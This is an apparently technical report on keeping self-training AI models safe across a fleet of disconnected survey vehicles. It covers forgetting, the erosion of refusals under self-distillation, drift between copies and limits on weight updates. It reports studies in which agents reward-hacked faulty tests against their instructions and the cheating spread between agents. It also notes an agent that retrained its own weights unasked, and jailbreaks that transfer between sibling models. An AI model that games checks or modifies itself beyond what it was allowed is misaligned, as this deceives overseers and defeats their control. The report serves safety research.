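For the repair test mentioned earlier, the team overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems, the repaired copy solved 33.0 per cent, and the undamaged original solved 58.5 per cent. This kind of repair might be useful on a spacecraft if radiation damaged its model, but only if it had no intact copy of the approved version to reload.

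*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a routine closer to the survey fleet's. An agent using a 27-billion-parameter model did simulated household tasks by day, edited its weights at night, and started each day with the weights from the night before. The agent kept an edit only if the edit also held up on practice tasks that were unavailable to it during the night. In four nights it kept one edit, on the second night. With that edit, the agent completed 45.2 per cent of new tasks, compared with 41.6 per cent for the original, and wasted fewer steps on replies that reached the length limit before naming an action.

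This rule would help a disconnected fleet because most nights would leave the weights unchanged. If one night in four produced a new version, the 50 vehicles would return with a history of 750 versions instead of 3,000, though four nights are too few to predict that ratio. The acceptance tests in both studies measured success at the task, so an edit that weakened refusals could pass them. A developer would have to add harmful requests to the reserved tests and reject any edit that lowered the refusal rate. In their first paper, Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every edited model for safety and confirm it before use, which is impossible during a blackout.

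Another method limits which inputs a change can affect. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a coding agent added new components to a small model, each with a gate that stays at exactly zero unless a particular kind of input opens it. The altered model therefore computes the same results as the original on unrelated text. The components gave the model specific skills, such as multiplication, without making it better in general. That might be enough for a vehicle that needs to read one new instrument, but the experiment relied on a far more capable AI system to write the components.

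### Why training erodes what it does not practise

Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. It quickly stopped getting the first set of sums right.

A short calculation shows why almost any change does some harm. Suppose earlier training has brought the error L on an old task close to its lowest point. If new training then moves the weights by a small amount δ, the old error changes by roughly

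ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is a table that records how steeply the error rises in each direction. At a low point every direction leads upwards or stays level, so the old task can only get worse or stay the same. Moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the damage.

The damage from repeated updates depends on whether they move the weights in the same direction. If 60 nightly updates are equally large and all point the same way, they do 3,600 (60²) times as much damage as one. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel out and do only about 60 times as much. The formula behind these figures holds only for small changes, and a refusal rate cannot fall below zero, so 3,600 is not a literal estimate. But the formula suggests that a vehicle that learns the same lesson every night is at greater risk than one that learns different lessons, even if a single night's update looks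 harmless in both.

Refusals are especially vulnerable because a model rewarded for, say, solving coding problems loses no reward when it refuses less. Liu and colleagues traced refusals in their three models to less than 2 per cent of the internal features they could identify, so a fairly local change can weaken them a lot. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow because developers usually add it at the end of training.

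Earlier work on fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, but to a lesser degree. In the later experiments, the model trains repeatedly and chooses its own training data.

### Which kinds of training forget least

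How a model is taught a new skill can greatly affect which old abilities it loses. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model imitates text that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared the two in *RL's Razor* (2025) and found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better at the same level of new skill. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. A model that learns from its own answers tends to find a solution close to what it already does, whereas imitation can move it much further away.

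The misevolution results are more worrying in this light because the models lost their refusals under Absolute-Zero, which is reinforcement learning on a model's own answers and so one of the methods that cause less forgetting. In these comparisons, forgetting usually means losing abilities such as general knowledge or reasoning, and a method can preserve those while refusals disappear.

Another proposed method for learning without forgetting is *self-distillation*, in which the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a request and extra information, such as feedback or a worked example, while the student is given only the request. Training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model behaves as if it had the extra information. The updated model then serves as both teacher and student in the next round.

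Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested what repeated rounds do to refusals. They used 20 harmful requests that the models already handled safely, and the teacher's extra information was a harmless remark such as "Excellent". With S for the student's probabilities and T for the teacher's at each word, the two variants minimise

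on-policy: Σ KL(S‖T), on text that the student writes

off-policy: Σ KL(T‖S), on text that the teacher writes.

Although the models were learning from their own safe answers, the off-policy variant raised compliance with a separate set of 440 harmful requests from 31 to 97 per cent in Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, and from 26 to 94 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-4. With the same remark, the on-policy variant raised compliance less, to between 47 and 57 per cent in the two models, but with the remark "I like Owls" Qwen3 reached 73 per cent. When the remark told the model not to help, compliance stayed about the same or fell.

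The team took these figures from the stage of each training run when harm scores were highest. Scores in maths and instruction-following did not fall noticeably during training, so a company that tested only the model's usefulness would not have noticed the problem. The effect appeared in models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights and was more severe in the larger ones.

Training on randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the problem, but training on harmless requests that the team had selected with a search algorithm did, raising Qwen3's compliance to 53 per cent on-policy and 83 per cent off-policy. Nobody would run such a search on a survey vehicle, and its journeys are probably more like the random requests than the selected ones. Still, the result shows that a filter that only removes harmful-looking material is not a sufficient safeguard.

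Adapters reduce forgetting only somewhat. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and measured how well it still answered general-knowledge questions. Its score dropped by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, by 71 per cent with LoRA adapters, and by 11 per cent when the team updated only the memory entries that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. LoRA also did not preserve the refusals of the Llama chat model mentioned earlier, so an adapter's main advantage is still that the developer can remove it.

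Replay mixes old training data with the new. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that a mix with 5 per cent old data was enough when a model moved from one large collection of English text to another, while a move from English to German took 25 per cent. Replay combined with a suitable learning-rate schedule matched retraining from scratch on all the data. A vehicle could easily store a few thousand examples for replay.

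However, the replayed data must contain the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed random harmless requests into the training on harmful ones, and compliance still rose. The survey company would need to replay harmful requests paired with refusals it had written or checked beforehand. It should not let the model generate new refusals each night and learn from them by self-distillation, because that is close to the procedure that destroyed refusals in the experiment.

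On this evidence, a developer that has to allow weight updates would do best to combine reinforcement learning on the model's own answers with an adapter and replayed refusals. No experiment described here tested that combination over many rounds.

### Sixteen thousand examples in 60 nights

The laboratory runs took little time, but they were not small compared with the training a vehicle might do. Liu and colleagues trained for 500 steps of 32 examples each, or 16,000 examples in all. A vehicle that trained on 267 examples a night would reach the same total by the end of its 60 days. It would complete the first 200 steps on night 24, and most of the loss of refusals would have occurred by then.

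The comparison is rough because the laboratory models trained on very different material. They solved maths and coding problems with clear answers, and thousands of similar problems may well push the weights in the same direction. A vehicle's recordings would be more varied, which might slow the decline, but they would also be less reliable. The model could learn the same mistake from a faulty sensor for weeks.

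The researchers did not try to preserve safety in the runs that showed these losses. They rewarded only performance on the task, did not replay refusals, and had no rule for stopping the training when safety scores fell. The results therefore describe what happens without protection, and a careful developer should do better. It is unclear how much better, since Shao and colleagues' extra safety training recovered only part of the loss.

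The models that changed their weights were mostly small and freely downloadable, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, and the largest had 70 billion. None of these studies repeatedly trained a leading model of late 2026. Greater size is no reason for confidence, since the damage from self-distillation increased with model size and the note-keeping agent that stopped refusing had 480 billion weights. Newer models' refusals may still hold up better.

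The survey company only needs to answer these questions for its own vehicle. Before departure, it could run its nightly training on the ground for 16,000 examples, using recordings from earlier journeys, and test refusals every ten steps as Shao and colleagues did. It should run each test with and without the vehicle's accumulated notes to find out whether it would have to restore the weights, the notes or both.

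## Experiments on how copies of one model drift apart

A rehearsal on the ground shows how one copy of a model changes, but the survey company sends out 50 copies. They start with identical weights, and after one night of training no two are the same. The company can test a few returning vehicles and trust the rest if the copies stay close to one another, but it has to examine every vehicle if they drift far apart.

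Copies drift apart for three main reasons. Training involves chance, so two copies can differ even after training on the same data. Vehicles in different places record different data for their copies to train on. Copies that can read one another's work may imitate it. Most experiments look at only one of these causes, and few test safety.

### The same data with a different seed

Training software makes many random choices, including the order of the examples and the starting values of an adapter. A *random seed* is the number from which the computer generates these choices. Changing the seed gives a different training run with the same data and settings.

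In 2020 Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported that language models trained with different random seeds could do equally well on familiar kinds of sentence but differ on unfamiliar ones. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found disagreement on ordinary test questions too. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model than today's chatbots, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On yes-or-no questions about a short text, each of the five copies was right about 85 per cent of the time, but two copies disagreed on about 5 per cent of the questions on average. When the task was to decide whether a word meant the same in two sentences, average accuracy was 68 per cent and two copies disagreed on 21 per cent of the questions.

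Refusals vary with the random seed as well. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on general questions and answers that excluded anything related to safety, and repeated each run with five seeds. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. After four passes through one dataset, a Llama model with a billion weights scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

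That was the widest gap in the study, and the seed may not explain all of it. The models' outputs were partly random, and a single model's score changed when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test. Fine-tuning made every copy substantially more harmful than the original, whatever the seed, although how much more depended partly on chance.

Copies of one model may be more alike in their weak points than in their scores. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often thousands of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) worked on different models. Some pairs of models shared a pretraining run, the long first stage of training on general text, and then received the same safety training with a different seed. The jailbreaks' success rates on these pairs correlated at 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement,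 compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67 per cent of pairs with a shared pretraining run and 27 per cent of pairs without one.

The survey vehicles share a pretraining run, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. But the models in those pairs differed only in the order of their later training examples, while each vehicle trains on its own recordings, so 0.984 is probably close to the highest correlation the company could expect.

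The two studies are consistent with each other, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. If one vehicle complied with every jailbreak nine percentage points more often than another, their results would still correlate perfectly. So a new seed can change how often refusals fail while the prompts that defeat them stay mostly the same. Someone who found a jailbreak on one captured vehicle could probably use it on many of the others.

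### Why different data pull copies apart

Engineers who use federated learning have studied the effect of local data for years, because it makes their shared model worse. Their standard method is *federated averaging*, which Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning*, set out in three steps:

1. A server sends the current shared model to some of the devices.
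2. Each of those devices trains its copy on its own data for several steps.
3. The devices send back their new weights, and the server averages them into the next shared model.

Devices with more data count for more in the average. If device k has Nₖ of the N examples and ends with weights wₖ, the new shared model is

w = Σ (Nₖ/N) · wₖ

The server then starts again from the first step, so the copies regularly return to a common version. For the survey fleet, the whole 60-day blackout is one very long second step.

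The copies start that step with identical weights but separate during it, an effect known as *client drift* (a device in such a system is usually called a "client"). *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) attributes the drift to differences in the devices' data. Each device's weights move towards values that suit its own examples, and they can move further if the device takes more steps before the next contact.

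A model with only one weight, w, is enough to show how this works. Suppose vehicle A drives on gravel, where w = 2 works best, and vehicle B drives on rock, where w = 10 works best. B's error rises three times as steeply as A's when w is wrong:

error of A = ½(w − 2)²

error of B = (3/2)(w − 10)²

The sum of the two errors is lowest at w = 8, so let that be the approved version. At each training step, a vehicle moves w downhill by 0.1 times the slope of its own error. After E steps the two copies have reached

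A: 2 + 6 × 0.9ᴱ

B: 10 − 2 × 0.7ᴱ

The last two columns of the table show the average a server would compute at that point and the sum of the two errors if both vehicles used that average.

| Steps without contact | w on A | w on B | Distance apart | Average | Total error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 7.40 | 8.60 | 1.20 | 8.00 | 24.0 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 9.94 | 5.85 | 7.02 | 25.9 |
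| 60 | 2.01 | 10.00 | 7.99 | 6.01 | 32.0 |

After one step the two changes cancel, and the average is still the best compromise. *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (2026) describes the general case, in which individual devices can still pull hard in opposite directions at the best shared setting. With more steps the changes no longer cancel, because B soon nears its own best value and almost stops while A keeps moving. After 60 steps the averaged model's total error is a third higher than the approved version's.

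Each vehicle's setting is now almost exactly right for its own terrain, so neither has malfunctioned, and this might suit a company that wanted 50 specialists. But if A had to cross rock on the way home, its error there would be about 96, compared with 6 for the approved version. The averaged model also differs from both returning copies, so tests of those two would not cover it.

A formula in *FedLNS* (2026), a paper on manipulated contributions to shared language models, limits how far local training can depart from the direction of its first step. If L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, η the step size and G the steepest slope that a device meets, then

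|average slope over E steps − first slope| ≤ L · η · G · (E − 1) / 2

With one step the limit is zero, which matches the table. For vehicle A over ten steps it is 1 × 0.1 × 6 × 9/2 = 2.7, and the true difference is 2.1. Over 60 steps the limit is 17.7 and the true difference is 5.0. The formula is informative for short gaps, but over a long blackout it allows far more drift than occurs.

### What long gaps and late updates cost

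The largest tests of language models with long gaps between synchronisations come from DiLoCo, a method for training one model in several data centres with slow links between them. Each centre trains its own copy for a set number of steps, then the centres combine their changes. The usual measure is *loss*, the model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, varied the gap between combining the copies from 1 to 300 steps. Combining after every step gave the worst results. At longer gaps, loss rose as the gap grew, but less for larger models. According to *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), very short gaps produce small, noisy updates, while very long ones let the copies drift apart.

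*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four copies of a model with 134 million weights. Loss rose about 2 per cent, from 2.959 with 10 steps between contacts to 3.016 with 75. Applying updates late raised loss more: with 30 steps between contacts, loss was 2.961 when the copies applied each combined update immediately and 3.117 when they applied it one round late. Loss also rose with the number of copies, from 2.941 with two to 3.143 with 16, again with 30 steps between contacts.

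All the copies in those tests drew on the same pool of text, so the results show the effect of long gaps but not of different data. Measured in training steps, the gaps are not much shorter than the blackout. If a vehicle trains on 16,000 examples in batches of 32, as in the comparison with the laboratory runs above, it takes 500 steps in 60 days. But DiLoCo's copies combine their changes many times during training, which removes their differences each time, while the fleet combines its changes only once, at the end. *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that DiLoCo usually builds a model from scratch, whereas a fleet starts from a finished one.

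A long gap between contacts does more harm when the copies train on different data. Liu, Zou and colleagues trained adapters for a model that handles text and images, using ten simulated devices with different mixtures of social-media posts about news events and disasters. With ordinary federated averaging, accuracy on the news posts fell from 73.8 to 71.2 per cent when each device made four passes through its data between contacts instead of one. On the disaster posts, the same change lowered accuracy by 10.8 points. Making the devices' data more dissimilar lowered accuracy on the news posts from about 81 to 69 per cent.

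The team also tested what happens when some devices fall behind. When 30 per cent of the devices kept training on the previous subject after each change of subject, accuracy fell from 73.8 to 65.7 per cent. Contributions from these devices are *stale*, meaning that they belong to an earlier stage of the shared model's training.

In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny language model on five devices, each using a different language, to study staleness, measured as the number of times the shared model had changed since a device took its copy. When one device was fast and the other four were 15 times slower, loss was 7.81 if the server applied each contribution on arrival and 6.62 if it waited for all five. The team's correction, which weakens the parts of a late contribution that conflict with the shared model's recent direction, reduced the loss only from 7.81 to 7.64.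 They suggest that discarding very stale contributions may sometimes be better than correcting them.

A fleet that returns together avoids this problem, because all 50 sets of changes start from the same approved version. The problem arises if the company merges the changes from the first vehicles to return, sends out the result, and then another vehicle comes back on day 75. Waiting for the late vehicle would delay the merge but avoid the mismatch. The company also has to choose which returning changes to accept, and filtering them is part of merging.

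None of these studies tested refusals, which can weaken while other abilities hold up.

### A simulated fleet that separated in a second

One simulation is structured much like the survey fleet, though its networks are tiny. In *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Satellite Routing*, Lozano-Cuadra, Soret and colleagues (2024) gave 140 simulated satellites the same network for deciding where to forward data. Each satellite then kept training its copy by reinforcement learning on the traffic it handled.

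The team put identical inputs through all the copies and scored how similar their responses were, with 1 meaning complete agreement. After one second of simulated traffic the average score was 0.8, and some pairs had fallen to 0.3. The network was congested, and satellites in busy places had tried new routes to avoid the queues. Satellites far from the ground stations handled little traffic and had changed least.

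The experiments suggest that the copies of the model on the survey company's vehicles may drift by very different amounts. A copy whose vehicle had an uneventful journey may come back almost unchanged, and testing it would reveal little about one that spent weeks in difficult terrain.

When each satellite averaged its network with a neighbour's, similarity rose by about a tenth. Averaging across the whole constellation necessarily brought every similarity score back to 1, because it gave all the satellites the same weights. This does not show that the averaged network was good at routing. The one-second timescale also does not indicate how fast a language model would drift, because thousands of packets can cross a satellite network in that time.

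### Holding the copies together

The simplest correction, FedProx, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model. Device k minimises

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²

where Fₖ is the error on its own data, w₀ the shared model it started from and μ the strength of the penalty. In the one-weight example with μ = 1, long training would take vehicle A to 5 instead of 2 and vehicle B to 9.5 instead of 10. The distance between them shrinks from 8 to 4.5, and their average is 7.25, closer to the best compromise of 8. In exchange, A adapts only halfway to its gravel.

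A vehicle can calculate the penalty during a blackout because it needs only a stored copy of the approved version. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, the penalty raised accuracy modestly, from 73.8 to 75.4 per cent on the news posts and from 70.9 to 72.0 per cent on the disaster posts. Their own method, which also replays artificial examples of earlier material, reached 86.3 and 84.4 per cent, but its accuracy on the news posts fell by 2.8 points when devices made four passes between contacts instead of one.

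Another correction, SCAFFOLD, changes the direction of each training step. A device keeps an estimate cₖ of the direction in which its own data pull the model, and the server supplies c, the average for all devices. At every step the device subtracts its own pull and adds the average:

w ← w − η · (∇Fₖ(w) − cₖ + c)

Here ∇Fₖ(w) is the slope of the device's own error. At w = 8, vehicle A has a slope of 6 and vehicle B a slope of −6, so the average is zero. With those values stored, each vehicle's correction cancels its slope, so both stay at 8 however many steps they take.

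This is excellent for training a shared model but nearly useless for the survey fleet, because in this example it prevents all adaptation. The average direction would also go out of date during a blackout, because the server could not send a new one. Liu, Zou and colleagues left SCAFFOLD out of their comparison, so their results do not show how it would perform on a language model's adapters.

The company therefore has to decide how much its vehicles should differ. A penalty lets it choose a point between 50 specialists and 50 near-identical copies, but it would still need to compare the copies' answers, including their refusals.

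### Copies that imitate one another

Vehicles that have lost contact with the company may still meet in the field and exchange notes. A bad habit could then spread between them even if no weights changed.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with teams of AI agents working on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents were told not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test, a form of *reward hacking* (getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded). The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

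Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Telling a lone agent that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also encouraged cheating, which occurred in 30 of 68 cases.

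An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A likely reason is that the record still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

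Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share was 44 per cent among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, compared with 2 per cent among the rest.

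The cheating spread through what the agents saw, while their weights stayed fixed. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, a fresh agent that received only an earlier agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent if it had not. Removing the shared record therefore seems to remove most of the effect. The habit lasted longer within one continuing conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

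The results also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem with one broken test, so the percentages do not apply to route planning. But a model on a survey vehicle could have a similar opportunity to cheat if the vehicle's software accepted an instrument check as complete whenever the log contained a plausible number.

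Nightly training could make such imitation permanent. A vehicle that copied a shortcut by day would record it as a success and might train on it that night. Deleting the shared notes would then not be enough. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set causes lasting harm. Until someone tests this, the company should exclude from the nightly training data both material from other vehicles and any journeys on which the vehicle followed it.

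### What one clean result says about the other 49

Suppose the company thoroughly tests one of the 50 returning vehicles, picked at random. If ten are faulty, the test will still find nothing wrong four times out of five. If 25 are faulty, it will find nothing wrong half the time. The number of copies to inspect at reconnection is a statistical question, but one is too few unless the company has good reason to think the copies changed alike.

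If chance were the only cause of difference between the vehicles, the company would have some reason to think that one vehicle's test result applies to the others, because the models in the jailbreak study that shared a pretraining run had very similar weak points. But it should not assume that the other vehicles' refusal rates match the tested one's exactly, since Fraser and colleagues found a gap of nine points between seeds in their worst case. If the tested vehicle only just passed, that would be weak evidence that the rest would pass too.

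The inference is much weaker still when copies have learned from different data. One vehicle may have spent 60 nights learning from a faulty sensor that no other vehicle had. The company would do better to choose test vehicles by where they went and what they recorded, starting with the most unusual journeys, than to test whichever return first. If vehicles exchanged notes, it should also test at least one from each group that was in contact, because imitation produces clusters of failures. In Vaid's networks, testing an agent with no cheating neighbours would have been a very misleading guide to the behaviour of an agent surrounded by cheaters.

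A failure in one copy is better evidence about the others than a clean result is. Chang and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the jailbreaks that worked at least nine times in ten on one model also worked that often on its sibling from the same pretraining run. If a returning vehicle fails on a particular request, the company should first put that request to all 49 others, which takes far less time than 49 full examinations.

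None of these experiments trained dozens of copies of a safety-trained chat model on different data for weeks and then compared their refusals. The company could run a small version before departure by training five copies on the same old recordings with different seeds and another five on recordings from five different regions, then giving all ten the same harmful requests. If refusal rates varied much more in the second group than in the first, the company would know that regional differences affect refusals more than chance does, and that a good test result from one region should not be treated as evidence of safety in another.

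## Limits on updates that a device can enforce by itself

The company cannot intervene while its 50 copies drift, but it can install limits on each vehicle before departure. To enforce a limit without contact, each vehicle needs a stored copy of the approved version, a rule, and software that applies the rule before new weights take effect. The model must not be able to change that software. The agent that retrained itself without being asked in Irregular's experiment could write to its own weights, so a limit built into a nightly training program would not have stopped it. It is better to put the limit in the program that loads the weights each morning, which can reject any version that breaks the rule.

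A model with two weights is enough to compare several kinds of limit. Suppose it rates how dangerous a slope is:

score = w₁ × steepness + w₂ × looseness

The vehicle halts if the score is 9 or more. In the approved version, steepness and looseness each have a weight of 2. The vehicle must halt at the company's two test slopes, a steep one (steepness 4, looseness 2) and a loose one (steepness 2, looseness 4). Both score 12.

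### Fewer steps, smaller steps and adapters

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of training steps, but it would have to be low. In Liu, Fu and Ho's experiments, models' refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps. If the decline was steady, just 50 steps would have lowered them by four or five points.

A cap on each night's change delays dangerous behavior but doesn't prevent it. If the cap is 0.02 and each night's recordings lower w₁ by that much, w₁ reaches 1.24 on night 38. The steep slope then scores 8.96, so the vehicle drives onto it. To prevent this, the cap has to apply to the total change since the approved version.

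*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes three ways to limit the total change to a model's weights: by its overall size, its rank, or the number of weights that differ. Overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Very different updates can have the same overall size. Changing 16 million weights by 0.001 each gives a size of 4, and so does changing a single weight by 4.

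Limiting the rank of an update amounts to allowing only an adapter. The LoRA adapter described earlier, made of a 4,000 by 8 grid and an 8 by 4,000 grid, produces a change of rank 8 at most. But if the vehicle merged each night's adapter into the main weights and started a new one, the total change could reach rank 480 after 60 nights, so the vehicle should keep training the same adapter.

Shang and colleagues developed cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within such limits, for cases where the weights are secret, and tried them on GPT-2, a small language model. They state that staying within the limits does not make a model's behaviour benign. In the two-weight example, a safe limit is easy to find because the vehicle still halts at both slopes after any total change smaller than 0.67. Nobody can work out such a limit directly for a language model, so the developer has to guess it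 or find it by testing.

### Freezing parts and penalising change

A developer could instead freeze the weights that matter most for safety and let the rest change. This works only if the developer can find those weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for locating "safety regions" in language models, most of which had 7 to 13 billion weights. They ran each method with ten different sets of harmful requests. If a safety region were a property of the model rather than of the requests used to find it, the method should have found nearly the same region every time.

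They could not get the method that looks for whole layers to work. For the other three, they measured overlap as the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. The overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases, and 0.01 in one. It shrank when they removed the components that the model also needed for ordinary questions. With one method, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

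Experiments on freezing have also had conflicting results. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing the supposed safety region preserved refusals during fine-tuning and one in which it did not protect against fine-tuning attacks. The two-weight model shows one way freezing can fail. Freezing the steepness weight may not protect the vehicle on steep slopes, because the steep slope scores only 8.8 if the looseness weight falls to 0.4.

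*Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, lets every weight move but charges more for moving important ones. Training minimises

error on new data + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is a weight's approved value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. FedProx, described above, charges the same for every weight.

Strong enough training data can overcome any such penalty. Suppose new recordings pull w₁ towards 0 and the penalty pulls equally hard towards 2. The weight settles at 1, the steep slope scores 8, and the vehicle drives on. With a penalty twice as strong, the weight settles at 1.33 and the vehicle halts. To choose a strong enough penalty, the company would have to know before departure how hard the recordings would pull.

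In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured the problem in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. They trained agents on one 4 by 4 lake, then on another with the holes in different places. After unrestricted retraining on the second lake, only 10 per cent of journeys across the first were safe. With EWC the figure was 60 per cent, but it varied widely between the ten training runs.

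### A box in which every version passes

A firmer limit is a region of weights that the developer has proved safe in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, begin by defining what a safe way of updating would be. Let θ be the current weights and φ a measure of bad behaviour, such as the error rate on a task. An update mechanism M takes the weights and some new data D′ and returns a change to the weights. It is *δ-safe* if

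for every D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where E is the average over the inputs x and correct answers y of the original task. In words, whatever the model trains on, its average failure rate on the old task stays at or below δ.

Because the new data could be empty, the approved version must itself meet the standard. A mechanism that never changes anything is also δ-safe, so the definition does not guarantee any learning.

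To allow some learning, the team looks for a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region T around θ in which every setting of the weights meets the standard:

for every θ′ in T: E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

A larger region leaves the model more room to learn. Finding the largest region is intractable when it can have any shape, so the team mainly uses boxes, which set a minimum and maximum value for each weight.

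Even a small box contains far too many settings to test one by one. The method instead passes ranges through the network, a technique called *interval bound propagation*. If a weight lies within r of μ and its input lies within s of m, their product lies within

|μ|s + r|m| + rs

of μm. Adding up such ranges gives a range for each unit, which becomes the input to the next layer. At the end, the method assumes the worst combination, with the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest for every wrong one. If the model still passes, every setting in the box passes. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

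If both weights in the two-weight model can range from 1.5 to 2.5, the first term on the steep slope lies between 6 and 10 and the second between 3 and 5, so the score lies between 9 and 15. The score on the loose slope has the same range, so the vehicle halts at both slopes for every pair of weights within these limits. The limits cannot be much wider, because if both weights could fall to 1.4, the lowest score would be 8.4, which is too low to make the vehicle halt.

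For a real network, an optimiser widens the box, subject to a growing penalty for breaking the limits. The team then recalculates the worst case for the finished box, because the optimiser can make the box too wide.

On the vehicle, enforcement is a single operation per weight, called *projection* or clamping. A weight that has left its permitted range goes back to the nearest end of it:

θᵢ ← min(max(θᵢ, lowestᵢ), highestᵢ)

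Suppose a night of training produces w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 2.2. The table shows what clamping does to this update and to a second one.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Steep slope | Loose slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 2.0, 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | halts at both |
| First update: 0.9, 2.2 | 8.0 | 10.6 | drives onto the steep slope |
| First update, clamped: 1.5, 2.2 | 10.4 | 11.8 | halts at both |
| Second update: 1.2, 2.8 | 10.4 | 13.6 | halts at both, but is outside the box |
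| Second update, clamped: 1.5, 2.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 | halts at both |

Clamping discarded part of the second update even though the update was harmless. A box guarantees that everything inside it is safe, but much of what it excludes may be safe too.

### Why this suits a blackout

The guarantee holds for every D′, which matters most to a company that cannot see what its vehicles record. A faulty sensor, a decoy or 60 nights of the same misleading data can push the weights only as far as the edge of the box. The guarantee also does not depend on the training method, so a bug in the nightly training program cannot break it as long as the clamp works.

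The company does the computationally intensive calculation once, before departure, and a vehicle needs only the list of permitted ranges. One certificate covers all 3,000 versions the fleet will produce. It also covers any version the company gets by averaging the returning copies' weights, because the average of values within a range is also within that range.

The box has to stay where it is. If a vehicle drew a new box of the same size around its latest weights every night, the weights could drift further from the approved version with each new box. In their experiments with several tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a new box after each task but keep only the part that lies inside all earlier boxes. That part can shrink until no further learning is possible.

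### How small the tested models were

The team first used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. The network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, with probably no more than 65,000 weights in total. Over 100 runs, the method was competitive with EWC and other established methods, which offer no guarantee. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to calculate the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

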